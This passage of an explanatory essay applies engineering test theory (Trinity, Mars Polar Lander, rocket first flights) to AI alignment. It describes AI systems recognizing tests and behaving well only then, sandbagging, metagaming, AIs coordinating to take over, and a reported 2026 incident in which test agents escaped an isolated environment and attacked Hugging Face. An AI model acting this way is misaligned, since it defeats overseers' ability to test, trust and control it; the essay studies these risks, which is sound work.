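In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish a system's failure rate from its "probability of perfection", the chance that it has no relevant faults. They argue that good engineering practice is evidence mainly about perfection. A test can also be evidence about whether a design is sound, and a single pass may be strong evidence that it is.

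Suppose engineers think there is a 30 percent chance that their design has a fatal flaw. A sound design always passes the test, and a flawed one passes with probability *q*. Out of 1,000 projects in this position, 700 have sound designs, and all of those pass. The other 300 are flawed, and 300*q* of them pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a design is flawed after it has passed once:

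0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7)

If a flawed design passes only 5 percent of the time, the chance of a flaw after a passed test is about 2 percent. If a flawed design passes half the time, the chance is about 18 percent. If it always passes, the chance stays at 30 percent, and the engineers have learned nothing from the test.

In a real test, a sound design may fail because of a bad instrument or a careless technician. A failure then no longer proves that the design is flawed, and a pass is somewhat weaker evidence that it is sound. But how much a pass proves still depends mostly on *q*.

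At Trinity, *q* was small, because a badly flawed implosion design would almost certainly have fizzled. The scientists also learned that the design had done more than barely pass, since even the lowest measured yield was far above the most pessimistic forecasts.

One explosion therefore nearly settled whether implosion worked. It provided hardly any evidence about how often a well-designed bomb would fail because of, say, a defective part. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on that failure rate was still 95 percent, so the scientists had to rely on their tests of the components.

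The landing gear test of Mars Polar Lander was at the other extreme. The sensors were miswired, so a lander with the fatal software flaw was certain to pass, and *q* for that flaw was therefore 1.

### When repeating a test helps

Whether more passes add evidence that a design is sound depends on why a flawed design would pass the first test. In both columns of the table below, the initial chance of a flaw is 30 percent, and a flawed design has a 50 percent chance of passing its first test.

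| Passes in a row | Chance of a flaw, if each flawed design has a fresh 50% chance every time | Chance of a flaw, if half of flawed designs always pass and half always fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% |
| 5 | 1% | 18% |

A loose connection that shakes open on about half of all flights fits the middle column. Each flight is another chance to catch it, and after five good flights it probably isn't there. In the right-hand column, the first test catches every flaw that repeating it could catch. Any flawed design that passes it will always pass, so a hundred more tests would teach the engineers nothing about the flaw.

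The Navy's depth tests of the Mark 14 torpedo relied on a recorder that gave misleading readings. More firings with the same recorder could not expose the error, but a few shots through a fishing net did. Engineers with money for five tests will often learn more from five different tests than from running the same one five times, although having fewer repeats makes intermittent faults harder to catch.

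Engineers can sometimes estimate *q* by planting a known fault and seeing whether the test catches it. This works only for kinds of faults they have already thought of.

### First flights of new rockets

The 30 percent in these examples is invented. A real program needs a basis for its starting estimate, and its developers may point to their past successes. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had worked on all *n* projects where it was used. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it will work on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that still leaves a one in seven chance of failure. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the others in some important way.

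Early failures are better recorded for rockets than for most technologies, but the counts vary widely. The FAA guide covers the first and second launches of new rockets worldwide from 1980 to 2002, and separates developers who had never launched successfully from more experienced ones. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first two launches of new or significantly modified American vehicles, all from developers with at least five earlier successes. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) covers only brand-new designs. Half of their maiden flights since 1990 had failed, though results improved after 2000. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which forecasts the reliability of US national security launches, published a separate count for small rockets.

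| Source | Launches counted | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | First and second, new developers, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 |
| FAA | First and second, experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 |
| Cross and Vesely | First and second, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 |
| Seradata | First, brand-new designs, 2000–2013 | 3 of 10 |
| The Aerospace Corporation | First, small rockets | 4 of 11 |

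For comparison, about 3 percent of orbital launch attempts in 2024 failed (eight of 259), according to Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*. Most of those rockets had flown before.

The sources in the table disagree partly because they define "new" differently. Cross and Vesely counted a vehicle as new if it had a different upper stage, so many of their vehicles were versions of rockets that already worked. The samples are also small. Five failures in 18 launches is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 10 to more than 50 percent. Older launches would add data, but The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) cautions against applying records from the start of the Space Age to modern vehicles.

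Recent launches don't settle how much a passed test proves. Kulu's *Small Launchers* (2025) describes several failed first flights by young companies. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum flew for about 30 seconds, and Gilmour Space's Eris lost thrust after 14 seconds. Space One's Kairos failed on its first two attempts. But the survey leaves out large rockets, and Blue Origin's much larger New Glenn succeeded on its first launch in early 2025, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025).

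These failures also result from both chance and design flaws. Cross and Vesely list installation mistakes, poor quality control, design errors, and faults that remain because of "limited entire-system testing" among the causes. They say conventional risk analyses understate early failures because the analyses usually model a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed many of its problems. A typical rocket's chance of failing on its first flight can be ten times the estimate for the mature rocket.

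For a hypothetical new rocket, Cross and Vesely put the chance of failure at 13 percent before the first flight, 7 percent after one success and 1.3 percent after ten successes with no failures. The last figure is much lower than the 26 percent upper bound calculated from the ten flights alone, because it is a best estimate that also uses the history of other rockets, while the bound is meant to be cautious. Their estimate is more useful if the new rocket resembles the old ones.

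These percentages don't carry over to other technologies, but they give a rough idea of how much can still go wrong after engineers have tested the parts and analyzed the design. Even experienced rocket developers lost about one in ten of these early flights by the most favorable count. A program without a full-scale test would first face this kind of risk in the critical attempt.

### When the subject can recognize the test

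An AI system with evaluation awareness might behave well only during tests, whereas a torpedo with a depth error doesn't correct its depth in response to being tested. If the system can always recognize a test, *q* is 1, and a pass leaves the chance of a flaw unchanged. More tests don't help, because the system would pass those the same way.

Passed tests can prove more if the system recognizes tests only some of the time. Suppose a flawed system has a 90 percent chance of recognizing each test, independent of the others, and behaves badly whenever it doesn't. Thirty passes would then lower a 30 percent chance of a flaw to about 2 percent. But if nine out of ten flawed systems recognize every test and the tenth recognizes none, the first pass lowers the chance to 28 percent and later passes don't change it. Researchers can measure how often current systems recognize tests, but an average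 of 90 percent fits both cases. To tell them apart, they would need to know whether the same systems succeed every time. In either case, a failed test would expose a problem that the passes had missed.

Developers can run an AI system far more often than anyone can launch a rocket. A million passes with no failures would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about three in a million. That bound covers only situations like the ones tested. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for ordinary software, requiring test cases to be statistically representative of real use. If a system behaves well until it can tell that a takeover attempt would succeed, and none of the million tests gave it that impression, the bound doesn't apply to the critical attempt.

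## Whether alignment can have a safe full-scale test

A million passed tests reveal little about an AI that behaves well only while a takeover attempt would fail. The obvious remedy is to test it when an attempt would succeed. The argument that nobody can do this safely has three steps:

1. At some point, people's safety will depend on an AI declining an option to take control, because it would succeed if it tried.
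2. Developers can observe directly whether the AI declines only by giving it the option.
3. If the AI takes the option, people may not get a second try.

If all three are true, developers have to decide whether to trust the AI using evidence from situations in which it could not take over. The argument doesn't show that the AI would try to take over. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith remarks that he can be quite confident his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one. But developers would lack the kind of direct evidence that the Trinity test and the uncrewed Saturn V flights provided.

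### Before and After

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. On the book's website, *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development at the point where an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Before that point, researchers can learn from their mistakes. During this period, they have to find alignment methods that will still work after it.

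Their example is a co-worker you are considering making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching him, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the job. A real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. He had no comparable option during the trial, so his good behavior in the town is weak evidence of how he would govern the country.

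Yudkowsky makes similar comparisons in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. You can't find out whether somebody is safe with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile, even if they are no smarter when they get the billion. A Greek city that chose its dictator by watching how a boy behaved would also have to deal with the boy's mind changing as he grew up. A superhuman AI could both have an option that the AIs developers had tested lacked and be a different, more capable mind.

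Carlsmith's trust in his friend is still reasonable, presumably because he has known the friend for years and knows a lot about how people behave. The argument therefore depends on developers lacking comparable knowledge about AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have very little.

If Anyone Builds It also warns that even a well-supported theory might not be enough. Suppose aliens promised to make humanity rich for completing an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, and to destroy humanity for failing. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have a great deal of evidence that they could do it, but they would be wrong, because the theory breaks down at such speeds. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

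This is a fair warning about going beyond the evidence, but Newton's mechanics was good enough to get Apollo to the Moon. A theory can be wrong in general and still work in the conditions where people use it. Both trips went beyond earlier tests, so developers can't tell from that alone which one a superhuman AI would resemble.

### Five things that make the gap harder to cross

Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test an AI in situations where they can tolerate bad behavior, and it then has to behave well in situations where it could cause a catastrophe. It only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one that anyone can imagine. Carlsmith thinks this might not be so difficult on its own, but he lists five other problems that make it worse.

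Even in a safe test, developers may be unable to tell whether an AI is behaving well, because the AI might take a long series of complicated actions in a field they don't understand. If they mistake a lie for an honest answer, they may reward it and teach the AI to lie more. Carlsmith cautions that nobody knows which mistakes in training lead to which dangers, and that an AI that cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over.

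Developers may also recognize bad behavior and still fail to train it away. Carlsmith's example is "jailbreaks", prompts that get an AI to break its own rules. In 2025, developers still struggled to prevent jailbreaks, even though the AIs were capable of refusing, people could see when an AI had not refused, and no catastrophe was at stake.

Many useful tests are unavailable for other reasons. Developers can't show an AI a world in which somebody really has cured cancer, or find out how it would act if it were much more intelligent. They can give it a few tasks that take many months, but probably not enough of them to train it well.

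As AIs become more capable, there will also be fewer situations in which a mistake during testing is harmless, unless developers get better at limiting what an AI can do. An AI skilled enough at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one skilled enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computer systems. Carlsmith thinks that in the extreme case there could be no safe tests left, so developers could not study a new level of capability at all before giving the AI a chance to cause a catastrophe.

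Bomb testers can prepare for a bigger explosion by moving farther away, as Castle Bravo's planners should have done. Distance doesn't protect people from a superhuman AI in the same way. A closer comparison is the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists could rule out only by calculation.

Developers would find it hard to do the same because of Carlsmith's two remaining problems. An AI may work against their tests, for example by deliberately performing badly to hide what it can do. Developers also understand little of what happens inside an AI. Bethe and his colleagues knew how hot air loses energy and could make pessimistic assumptions about the nuclear reactions they hadn't measured, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI's motives. A superhuman AI may even think with concepts that people can't understand.

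### Keeping AIs from having the option

One way out is to make sure that no AI could take control if it tried. Carlsmith explores this in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, where he separates four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind | How people would lose control | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI takes over without help from other AIs | Possible, and worth working toward |
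| Coordination | Several AIs take over together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping AIs from coordinating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to respond |

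No one person could conquer the world today without other people's cooperation. Carlsmith hopes the same could be true of any individual AI, if power stays widely spread and defenses keep improving. But people might need other AIs to maintain this balance. They might need a superhuman cybersecurity AI to stop a superhuman hacker, or another AI to supervise one whose work people can't follow. Those AIs could have a decisive advantage together even if none of them had one alone.

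Carlsmith sees some alternatives, such as tools that don't pursue goals of their own and limits on how AIs can communicate. But he expects that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably be able to take over by coordinating.

AIs' attempts to gain power can be correlated without a conspiracy. A war or natural disaster might make them more likely to succeed, and many AIs could respond to the same opportunity. One AI's visible attempt might also prompt others to join in. If two attempts came six months apart, people might recover from the first before the second began, but they would have much less chance of doing so if the attempts came within days of each other.

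Yudkowsky replies that a plan for AIs to restrain one another also has to work the first time it matters. He expects that AIs capable enough to overpower humanity would reach agreements that suited them and left people out. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit failed along with the main one because both ran the same software, and AIs trained in similar ways might also share a flaw. But a plan can lower the risk without being certain to work, and developers can test parts of it safely, for instance by checking how often one weak AI reports another's misconduct.

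Developers who rely on an AI being unable to take over have to be right about that, and Carlsmith points out that acting on such a claim is a critical attempt of its own. Developers can probably test an AI's abilities more easily than its goals, although an AI that hid its abilities would undermine those tests. They also might not know when they had reached the critical attempt, because each new AI might have only a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last.

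### Testing with a fake option

Developers could instead keep an AI confined but convince it that it could take over. If it declined, they would seem to have the evidence they needed without the danger.

If Anyone Builds It objects that this test works only on an AI weak enough to fool. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. A passed test would therefore be evidence about a less capable AI with a less convincing option than in the critical attempt.

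Researchers might make up for this by looking inside the AI. With a good enough theory of how it thinks, they could work out whether a simulated chance to take over put it in the same internal state as a real chance would. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is possible in principle, but reply that nobody could have tested the theory on an AI with a real chance to take over. The AI might also change as it became more capable, or build successors that worked differently.

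As an illustration, a commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* imagines a spacecraft whose software contains a variable that is always set to 1 during a test and to 0 when astronauts are aboard. Many other calculations depend on the variable, and the engineers can't read the code. Real spacecraft don't work like this, so a dummy of about the right weight can stand in for an astronaut.

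These objections show that a fake option is not a full-scale test, but it may still be useful. An AI that tries to take the option has probably revealed a problem, unless it recognized the test and was playing along. Every test in imitated conditions depends on a theory about how those conditions relate to the real ones. NASA's theory about heating Orion's shield on the ground was wrong before Artemis I and seems to have been about right before Artemis II. NASA could correct the theory because it had a damaged heat shield to study, whereas developers of a superhuman AI might get no chance to correct theirs.

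Carlsmith is more hopeful about what developers could learn from safe tests. AI researchers can test an AI in an enormous variety of situations at computer speed, while psychologists who experiment on people have to work slowly and within ethical limits (though he notes that ethical limits might apply to AIs too). If an AI does something worrying, researchers can change one detail of the situation at a time to find out what caused it. He imagines researchers pressing a button after each change to an AI's training to get a summary of its behavior in every situation that is safe to test. He finds it plausible that developers will soon test AIs' behavior much more thoroughly than anyone tests the people they trust most.

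Carlsmith doesn't think testing behavior would be enough by itself. Developers would first have to get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations and make sure it wasn't faking good behavior. They would still need to find out whether it would keep following instructions when it had a dangerous option, but it wouldn't be trying to hide the answer. They could then safely study similar changes in its situation, such as giving it more freedom than it was used to. Much of this depends on ruling out faked good behavior, and Carlsmith says the available approaches could easily fail.

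### How many tries there will be

Some people doubt that there will be a single decisive attempt. General-purpose AIs already exist and are too weak to overpower everyone. If they keep improving in steps, developers will have worked on aligning many of them before one becomes strong enough. That AI might differ only slightly from the one before it, so it would be odd to call aligning it a first attempt.

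Yudkowsky answers that a project can survive many small mistakes and still get only one chance as a whole. His example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929, drawing on its experience of the First World War. French commanders expected the wooded Ardennes to delay an invasion for at least three days, long enough to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France fell. The German army didn't arrive all at once, but France had no time to rebuild its defenses between one battalion and the next.

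Gradual progress therefore helps only if people can learn and make repairs faster than the situation changes. The example shows less about the odds of success because, as one commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one try and its plan worked.

Another commenter treats "first" and "critical" as separate matters of degree. A try is more of a first the more it differs from everything before it, and critical if failure would be unacceptable. A flight in a space capsule identical to ten others that have carried astronauts safely is critical for its crew but hardly a first. Developers could make an AI's critical attempt less of a first by running realistic tests of very similar situations, or less critical by adding monitoring and layers of protection.

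Small satellites called CubeSats show how a team's first attempt can draw on earlier launches. According to a former aerospace engineer in the same discussion, until about 2009 around half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 percent. The engineer thinks this was mostly because a few professional companies launched many copies of the same satellite, and because other teams could buy components that had already flown. Learning from earlier launches works well for CubeSats because losing one doesn't hurt anybody.

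There might also be several critical attempts. If each generation of AIs helps to build the next, people may need to trust every generation. Suppose each attempt has an independent one in three chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is then 56 percent over two attempts and 87 percent over five. But if each success made the next attempt half as risky, that chance would level off at about 53 percent.

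Carlsmith expects some improvement of this kind. Getting one AI safely through would be evidence that the method works, and the same AI could help prepare for the next one. The total risk would still depend heavily on the first attempt.

### Learning enough beforehand

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of dangers. In response, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused him of conflating the claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Another researcher, Sam Marks, objected that Yudkowsky's framing downplays the importance of trial and error.

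One reason to expect to learn a lot is that people could benefit whether a problem appears early or late. If AIs start deceiving people while they are still bad at it, researchers can study deception safely. If only very capable AIs deceive people, earlier ones can be used for a good deal of alignment research. The argument is appealing, but neither case guarantees enough progress. A method that stops clumsy deception might not stop skilled deception, and people could rely on the earlier AIs only if they knew those AIs were not already deceiving them.

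*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* argues more generally that developers could have only one critical try and still learn enough from safer situations to get it right. Carlsmith's example, the moon landing, also shows how much preparation this can take. AI developers would need an equivalent of Apollo 10, which rehearsed most of the mission without the most dangerous part.

Yudkowsky denies saying that people can learn nothing beforehand. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he says Mars Observer might have failed earlier if NASA had known less. NASA had learned a lot from previous probes, but not enough. A commenter defending him imagines a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent. Her friend replies that she is downplaying the importance of earning money, which doesn't answer her question.

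Yudkowsky also argues that moving from safe tests to a superhuman AI will be a much bigger change than moving a probe from a test chamber into space. One of his reasons is that researchers understand the inside of an AI far less than NASA's physicists understood space.

Another commenter replied that the disagreement must then be about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will carry over to dangerous ones, and that the essay's arguments can't settle this. Marks agreed and restated his view that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that people can lower it substantially by preparing with weaker AIs. He thinks how much they can lower it depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

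The quantitative reply seems right. The Maginot Line and Mars Observer show that serious people can learn a lot and still fail, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed, and Curiosity landed safely. In the earlier Bayesian example, the two sides disagree about how often a dangerously flawed AI would pass every safe test. We can't get that rate from stories about space probes, and the optimists don't know it either, although experiments on current AI systems provide some evidence.

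Some people think the number of tries matters less than how hard alignment is. Carlsmith points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. If ordinary training rarely produces an AI that wants power, one try may be enough.

Any way of going ahead might even be safe without people being able to tell. Carlsmith compares this to a version of the Trinity test in which Bethe was less sure of his calculations, but the atmosphere still wouldn't have caught fire. But Carlsmith also says that going ahead would be extremely scary if, as far as anyone could tell, there was a significant chance of disaster.

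Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is very hard, argues that good engineers succeed at dangerous projects partly by refusing the impossible ones. An aerospace engineer wouldn't agree to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops aging, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. He puts superhuman AI in the same category. His pessimism therefore seems to depend more on how little researchers understand than on how many tries they get. Someone who thought they understood AI much better could agree that there is only one try and still expect it to go well.

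### The five requirements of a full-scale test

Developers could test a superhuman AI under conditions where it could actually take control, or under conditions where it couldn't. Neither kind of test clearly meets all five requirements for a useful full-scale test.

| Requirement | The AI could take control | The AI could not take control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole system, at full capability | Met | Partly met |
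| Affordable failure | Unmet | Met, if the safeguards hold |
| Likeness to the real attempt | Met, because this is the real attempt | Disputed |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Unmet | Partly met |
| Time to repair and try again | Unmet | Depends on the developers |

Testing a superhuman AI at full capability conflicts directly with keeping failures survivable. Ground firings of the Space Shuttle's engines also gave up some realism, but the engineers knew roughly what they were leaving out. Developers who test an AI in confinement can't observe how it behaves when unconfined, which is what they most want to know.

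The conflict is less severe if Carlsmith's hope comes true and no single AI ever has a decisive advantage. Developers could then test each AI at full capability, in conditions much like ordinary use, and survive a failure. They still couldn't safely test all the AIs together if the group could take over. The AIs would then be like the parts of HealthCare.gov, which were tested separately and had their first real trial together on the day the site opened.

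Researchers disagree about whether a confined test is enough like the real attempt. On Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions it isn't, because both the AI and its options will have changed by the time of the real attempt. Carlsmith thinks developers might get close enough if they can prevent faking and understand AIs better than they do now. Marks thinks similarity is a matter of degree and expects preparation to help more if the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

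People would probably be unable to investigate after a successful takeover. If an AI failed a test in confinement, developers would in some ways be better off than Apollo's engineers, whose evidence was at the bottom of the ocean. They would still have the AI and could put it back in the same situation as often as they liked. They might find out exactly which situations caused the bad behavior, but they might not learn why without being able to see inside the AI.

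Developers would also need time for repairs. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* guesses that a leading AI company might pause for a month to make its AI safer, but not for a year, because its competitors would overtake it. The company would have to spend some of that time testing the repaired AI, a step that Mars Polar Lander's engineers skipped. Repeating the same test might not be enough, because an AI retrained on the situation it failed might have learned only how to behave in that situation.

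## What tests of current AI systems have caught and missed

Today's AI systems can't overpower humanity, so developers can test them at full capability and expect to survive a failure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, routinely run such tests. In 2026, OpenAI researchers forecast many everyday kinds of misbehavior fairly well by replaying real conversations. That July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) broke out of an OpenAI test and into another company's computers.

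### How well AI systems recognize tests

The simplest way to find out whether an AI can recognize a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The models read 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the output was for a user or for somebody scoring the system. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

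The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that always ranks the two correctly. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three big companies did better than its predecessors. Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but its earlier model was small and its later one large, so size may explain some of the improvement.

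Small differences between models' scores probably don't mean much, because the scores also depend on how researchers do the measuring. Transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every model that judged them. Questions that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. A model could hide its ability to recognize tests by giving wrong answers.

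Researchers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple statistical classifier on this activity to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifier did better than chance on all six models in the study, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they use it.

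A third method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

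Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, made this comparison for a new model called Beam. On most of its safety tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did in real use. The exception was a test of jailbreaks. This is mildly reassuring, but the report cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

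Some tests are easy to recognize because they look like exams, and developers can disguise those better. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that AI systems probably don't do yet. Even a well-disguised test of those risks could reasonably make a system suspicious if it knew how people normally use it, and presumably more so if the task offered a chance to take over the world.

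### Whether recognition changes behavior

Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by altering the model's awareness while keeping the situation the same. Anthropic did this by altering the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), the altered model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in honeypot scenarios, which offer an AI a tempting opportunity to do something wrong.

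Altering a model's internal activity provides better evidence than a correlation, although it could also affect the model's behavior in other ways. Li and colleagues cite two other groups that changed safety-related behavior with similar methods. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

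Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave because it recognizes a simulation and concludes that its actions there have no consequences. So a failed test can mislead developers too, although a false alarm is usually less harmful than a false pass.

Training may be making the problem worse. OpenAI studied metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade or supervise its work. Metagaming became more common in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and in newer models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and games. It seems natural that a model rewarded for high scores would learn to think about the scoring.

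*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of a model from one such training process. Metagaming increased, while the visible signs that the model was pursuing reward for its own sake stayed roughly flat. But a second method, which didn't rely on the model's written reasoning, found that reward-seeking had increased, much as a second kind of measurement exposed the error in the Mark 14's depth recorder. The paper's most likely explanation is that metagaming had made the visible signs unreliable.

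### Predicting behavior after release

Developers could make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI started with conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader measured how often the new model misbehaved in these replies, and the researchers used that rate to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Once the model was released, the same grader measured the rate in its real conversations.

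The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, including producing forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use.

The replayed conversations were much harder to recognize than ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues checked this in three ways with GPT-5.2:

| Sign of recognition | Real use | Ordinary tests |
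| --- | --- | --- |
| The model calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning considers how people will grade or supervise it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| Its reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

On each measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. When GPT-5.2 recognized an ordinary test, it often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

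For misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual safety tests use prompts that have caused trouble before, and they cover only some of the 20 categories of misbehavior. Where the two methods could be compared, replaying conversations got the direction right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests 54 percent, barely better than chance. OpenAI designed the usual tests to put models under stress, not to forecast how often they would misbehave.

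Before examining what happened after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers had also predicted that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. On average, the forecasts were not more accurate, because many rates had hardly changed. They did beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially, which are the ones developers would most want to know about.

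The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their large errors arose because the software they used to replay conversations didn't quite match the real product, a flaw similar to that of the Artemis heat shield tests. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

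The same method would have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, according to a later analysis. That result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about when they ran the analysis.

OpenAI's researchers tested their own method on their company's models and used an OpenAI model to do the grading. Outsiders would find the results hard to check without access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts from the public conversations also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in a given category about 64 percent of the time, somewhat better than chance.

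### Imitating the outside world

Chats are relatively easy to replay because a model only has to write a reply. An agent also changes files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers. An untested agent with access to real systems could do the damage developers are trying to predict. To test it without that access, they have to imitate those systems convincingly.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They had a second AI model simulate the outside world's response to each of the agent's actions. To make the responses more realistic, they gave this model the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some network services.

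They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The simulation fooled this judge 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

This is good evidence that developers can make a convincing fake environment for routine office work. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, since the judge was GPT-5.4 and the model under test was its successor, GPT-5.5. The researchers could also copy real sessions, but they would have none to copy when simulating a chance to seize control.

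### Failures that appeared during use

Pre-release tests can miss behavior that emerges only over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. A few employees had been using a new model built to work on problems for long periods. OpenAI suspended their access after the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught.

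OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. It then put the model back into a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

The failure was recoverable, and OpenAI had time to fix it and repeat the trial. But replaying known failures shows only that the repair works on those failures. The pre-release tests had missed them, so they may have missed others.

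### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they gained control of servers there and obtained some private data.

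OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

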